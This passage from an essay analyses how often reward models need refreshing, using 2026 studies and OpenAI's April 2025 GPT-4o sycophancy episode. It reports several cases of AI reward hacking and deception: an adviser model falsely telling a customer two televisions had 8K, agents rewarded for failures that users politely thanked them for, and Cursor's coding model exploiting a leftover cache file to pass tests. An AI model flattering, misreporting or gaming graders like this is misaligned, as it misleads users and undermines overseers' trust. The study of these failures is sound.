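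*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model at every training step without any new human judgements. The reward model scores the policy's latest responses, sorts them into those above and below the level it expects for the prompt, and trains on that sorting. Its average accuracy on six public tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, so even this kind of refresh can help a reward keep up with a changing policy. But if the reward model already preferred flattery, it would label flattering responses as good and become more confident in that preference.

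How often a reward model needs refreshing also depends on how much it learns from each judgement. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, acted as the expert, and a copy of the small model learned to imitate its grading. When the copy received no expert feedback, training recovered only 8% of the improvement possible with the expert grading every story. Refreshing the copy every 500 steps, with 1,500 newly graded stories each time, recovered about 80%. A schedule with more expert grading, which used 10,000 new stories every 800 steps, recovered all of it.

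The results held across reasonable refresh intervals as long as the copy learned from the expert's written reasoning. A copy that learned only the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of every refresh, although it had as much data as the schedule that used the most. A thumbs-up carries even less information than a score out of 100, so a click reward may well need refreshing more often than one trained on explanations. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. They also found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse. This supports OpenAI's decision to restore an older model, since retraining HH against a corrected reward might not have removed what it had learned.

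### Learning every night from polite users

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested daily updating over much longer periods. Small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. Some of the 127 runs lasted a simulated year.

One judge, a small separate model, read only the request and the user's reaction. In an online shopping task, it mistook polite thanks for approval when users had given up, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training on these failures. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to runs trained on true outcomes. They then slowly got worse. The judge was still accepting few failures, and the decline apparently happened because it accepted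 too few attempts of any kind.

Customer service was worse, because the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. Most of the attempts the judge accepted (80%) were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The judge had read the customers' reactions correctly, so reading them better could not have fixed this. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, runs tended to end worse when more of the accepted attempts were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures and final performance). These were small models and invented users, so a large commercial model might be more robust, but a fast loop can still do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

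### How many updates pass before harm shows

Users can correct a reward only after they know that something went wrong. If harm takes T days to show and the developer updates the policy every U days, about

T / U

updates go out before feedback can reflect the harm. With five-hour updates and harm that takes three days to show, that is 72/5, or about 14 updates. The table compares the systems described so far, using the fastest interval that each developer reports for Tab and Composer, and average or actual intervals for the others.

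| System | Time between updates | Updates if harm shows after 3 days | Updates if harm shows after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 hours | 48 | 1,440 |
| Cursor Composer | 5 hours | 14 | 432 |
| Kongsilp's simulated agents | 1 day | 3 | 90 |
| Anthropic's 2022 models | 1 week | 0.4 | 13 |
| Meta's characters | 31 days | 0.1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, from GG to HH | 28 days | 0.1 | 3 |

Most of the feedback on Composer arrives within an hour, so Cursor never falls even one update behind on faults that programmers notice immediately. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive more slowly as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours. They also see an advantage in this, because users will be judging a complete result.

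A large T/U is not harmful in itself, since frequent updates can be small. Suppose each five-hour update multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.1. If 10% of replies are flattering at the start, about 30% will be after 14 updates. A developer who made one big update that multiplied the odds by 3.8 would also arrive at 30%. What matters is how far the policy moves before the harm shows. If a developer is willing to let it move a distance D unchecked, its average speed should stay below

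D / T

per day. Refreshing the reward more often does not change T. It lets a developer safely go faster only where faults show quickly.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* argues that judgements collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *RLHS*. They trained small Llama models as shopping advisers for simulated customers, who could not see the products' features and had to ask. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. One adviser claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did.

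Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate the purchase and show the customer the outcome before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real value then rose together. They argue that the simulated outcomes do not have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the adviser cannot influence them. In effect, the simulation reduces T from days to seconds. Such a simulation is easier to build for buying a television, which either has a feature or lacks it, than for quitting a job or ending a relationship.

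### What each remedy would have changed in April 2025

The GPT-4o updates were far enough apart for their faults to show. HH followed GG after four weeks, and OpenAI recognised the problem three days after HH's rollout began. A one-week trial would have been long enough to reveal it if OpenAI had been measuring flattery.

*Faster refreshing* might have made things worse at first. If OpenAI had updated HH every five hours using new clicks, it would have released about 15 to 17 updates between the start of the rollout and the new system prompt on Sunday night, all trained on clicks from users who, on average, seemed to like the model. Those clicks might have reduced the most extravagant language, but probably not the habit of agreement. But smaller, more frequent updates would have let OpenAI release the memory changes, the newer data and the click reward separately and withdraw only the one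 that caused trouble, though it would still have needed a way to tell which one that was.

A slower rollout would have limited the number of people affected. HH reached everyone by Friday, two days before its fault was clear to OpenAI. If the company had stopped at 1% of its 500 million weekly users for three days, at most about five million people would have used HH. If 1% of them were furious, those 50,000 people would probably still have been enough to produce the same screenshots on Reddit. But OpenAI had already tried HH on a small group and found the averages reassuring, so a pause would have helped only if someone had been reading complaints and individual replies. It would also do little about slow harms, because catching a fault that takes 90 days to show would have meant holding HH back for three times as long as the gap between GG and HH.

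*An independent signal* would have addressed the cause most directly. A sycophancy test before release makes T effectively zero for the faults it measures, because it can catch them before they harm anyone. Such a test could have stopped HH, and perhaps GG too. Using such a signal as a training reward, as OpenAI later did for GPT-5, also reduces the flattery.

Independent signals can also fail, particularly once a policy trains against them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model trained on coding tasks that were graded by automatic tests, with no users involved. When asked to rebuild a deleted function, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the answer. Cursor discovered this with separate monitoring tools. A developer therefore needs at least one measure of flattery that is never used in training, like the preference model that Anthropic held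 back in 2022.

Developers could also use such a measure to decide when to refresh the reward. In one of their methods, Ye and Benton paused every 50 training steps, collected about 100 new expert grades, and updated the reward only if the grades had fallen significantly. They used most of their expert judgements for these checks and for choosing between candidate rewards. OpenAI could have done something similar by having independent raters grade a few hundred replies to weak business plans at regular points in training. Falling grades would have been a reason to stop and change the reward, however old the clicks behind it were.
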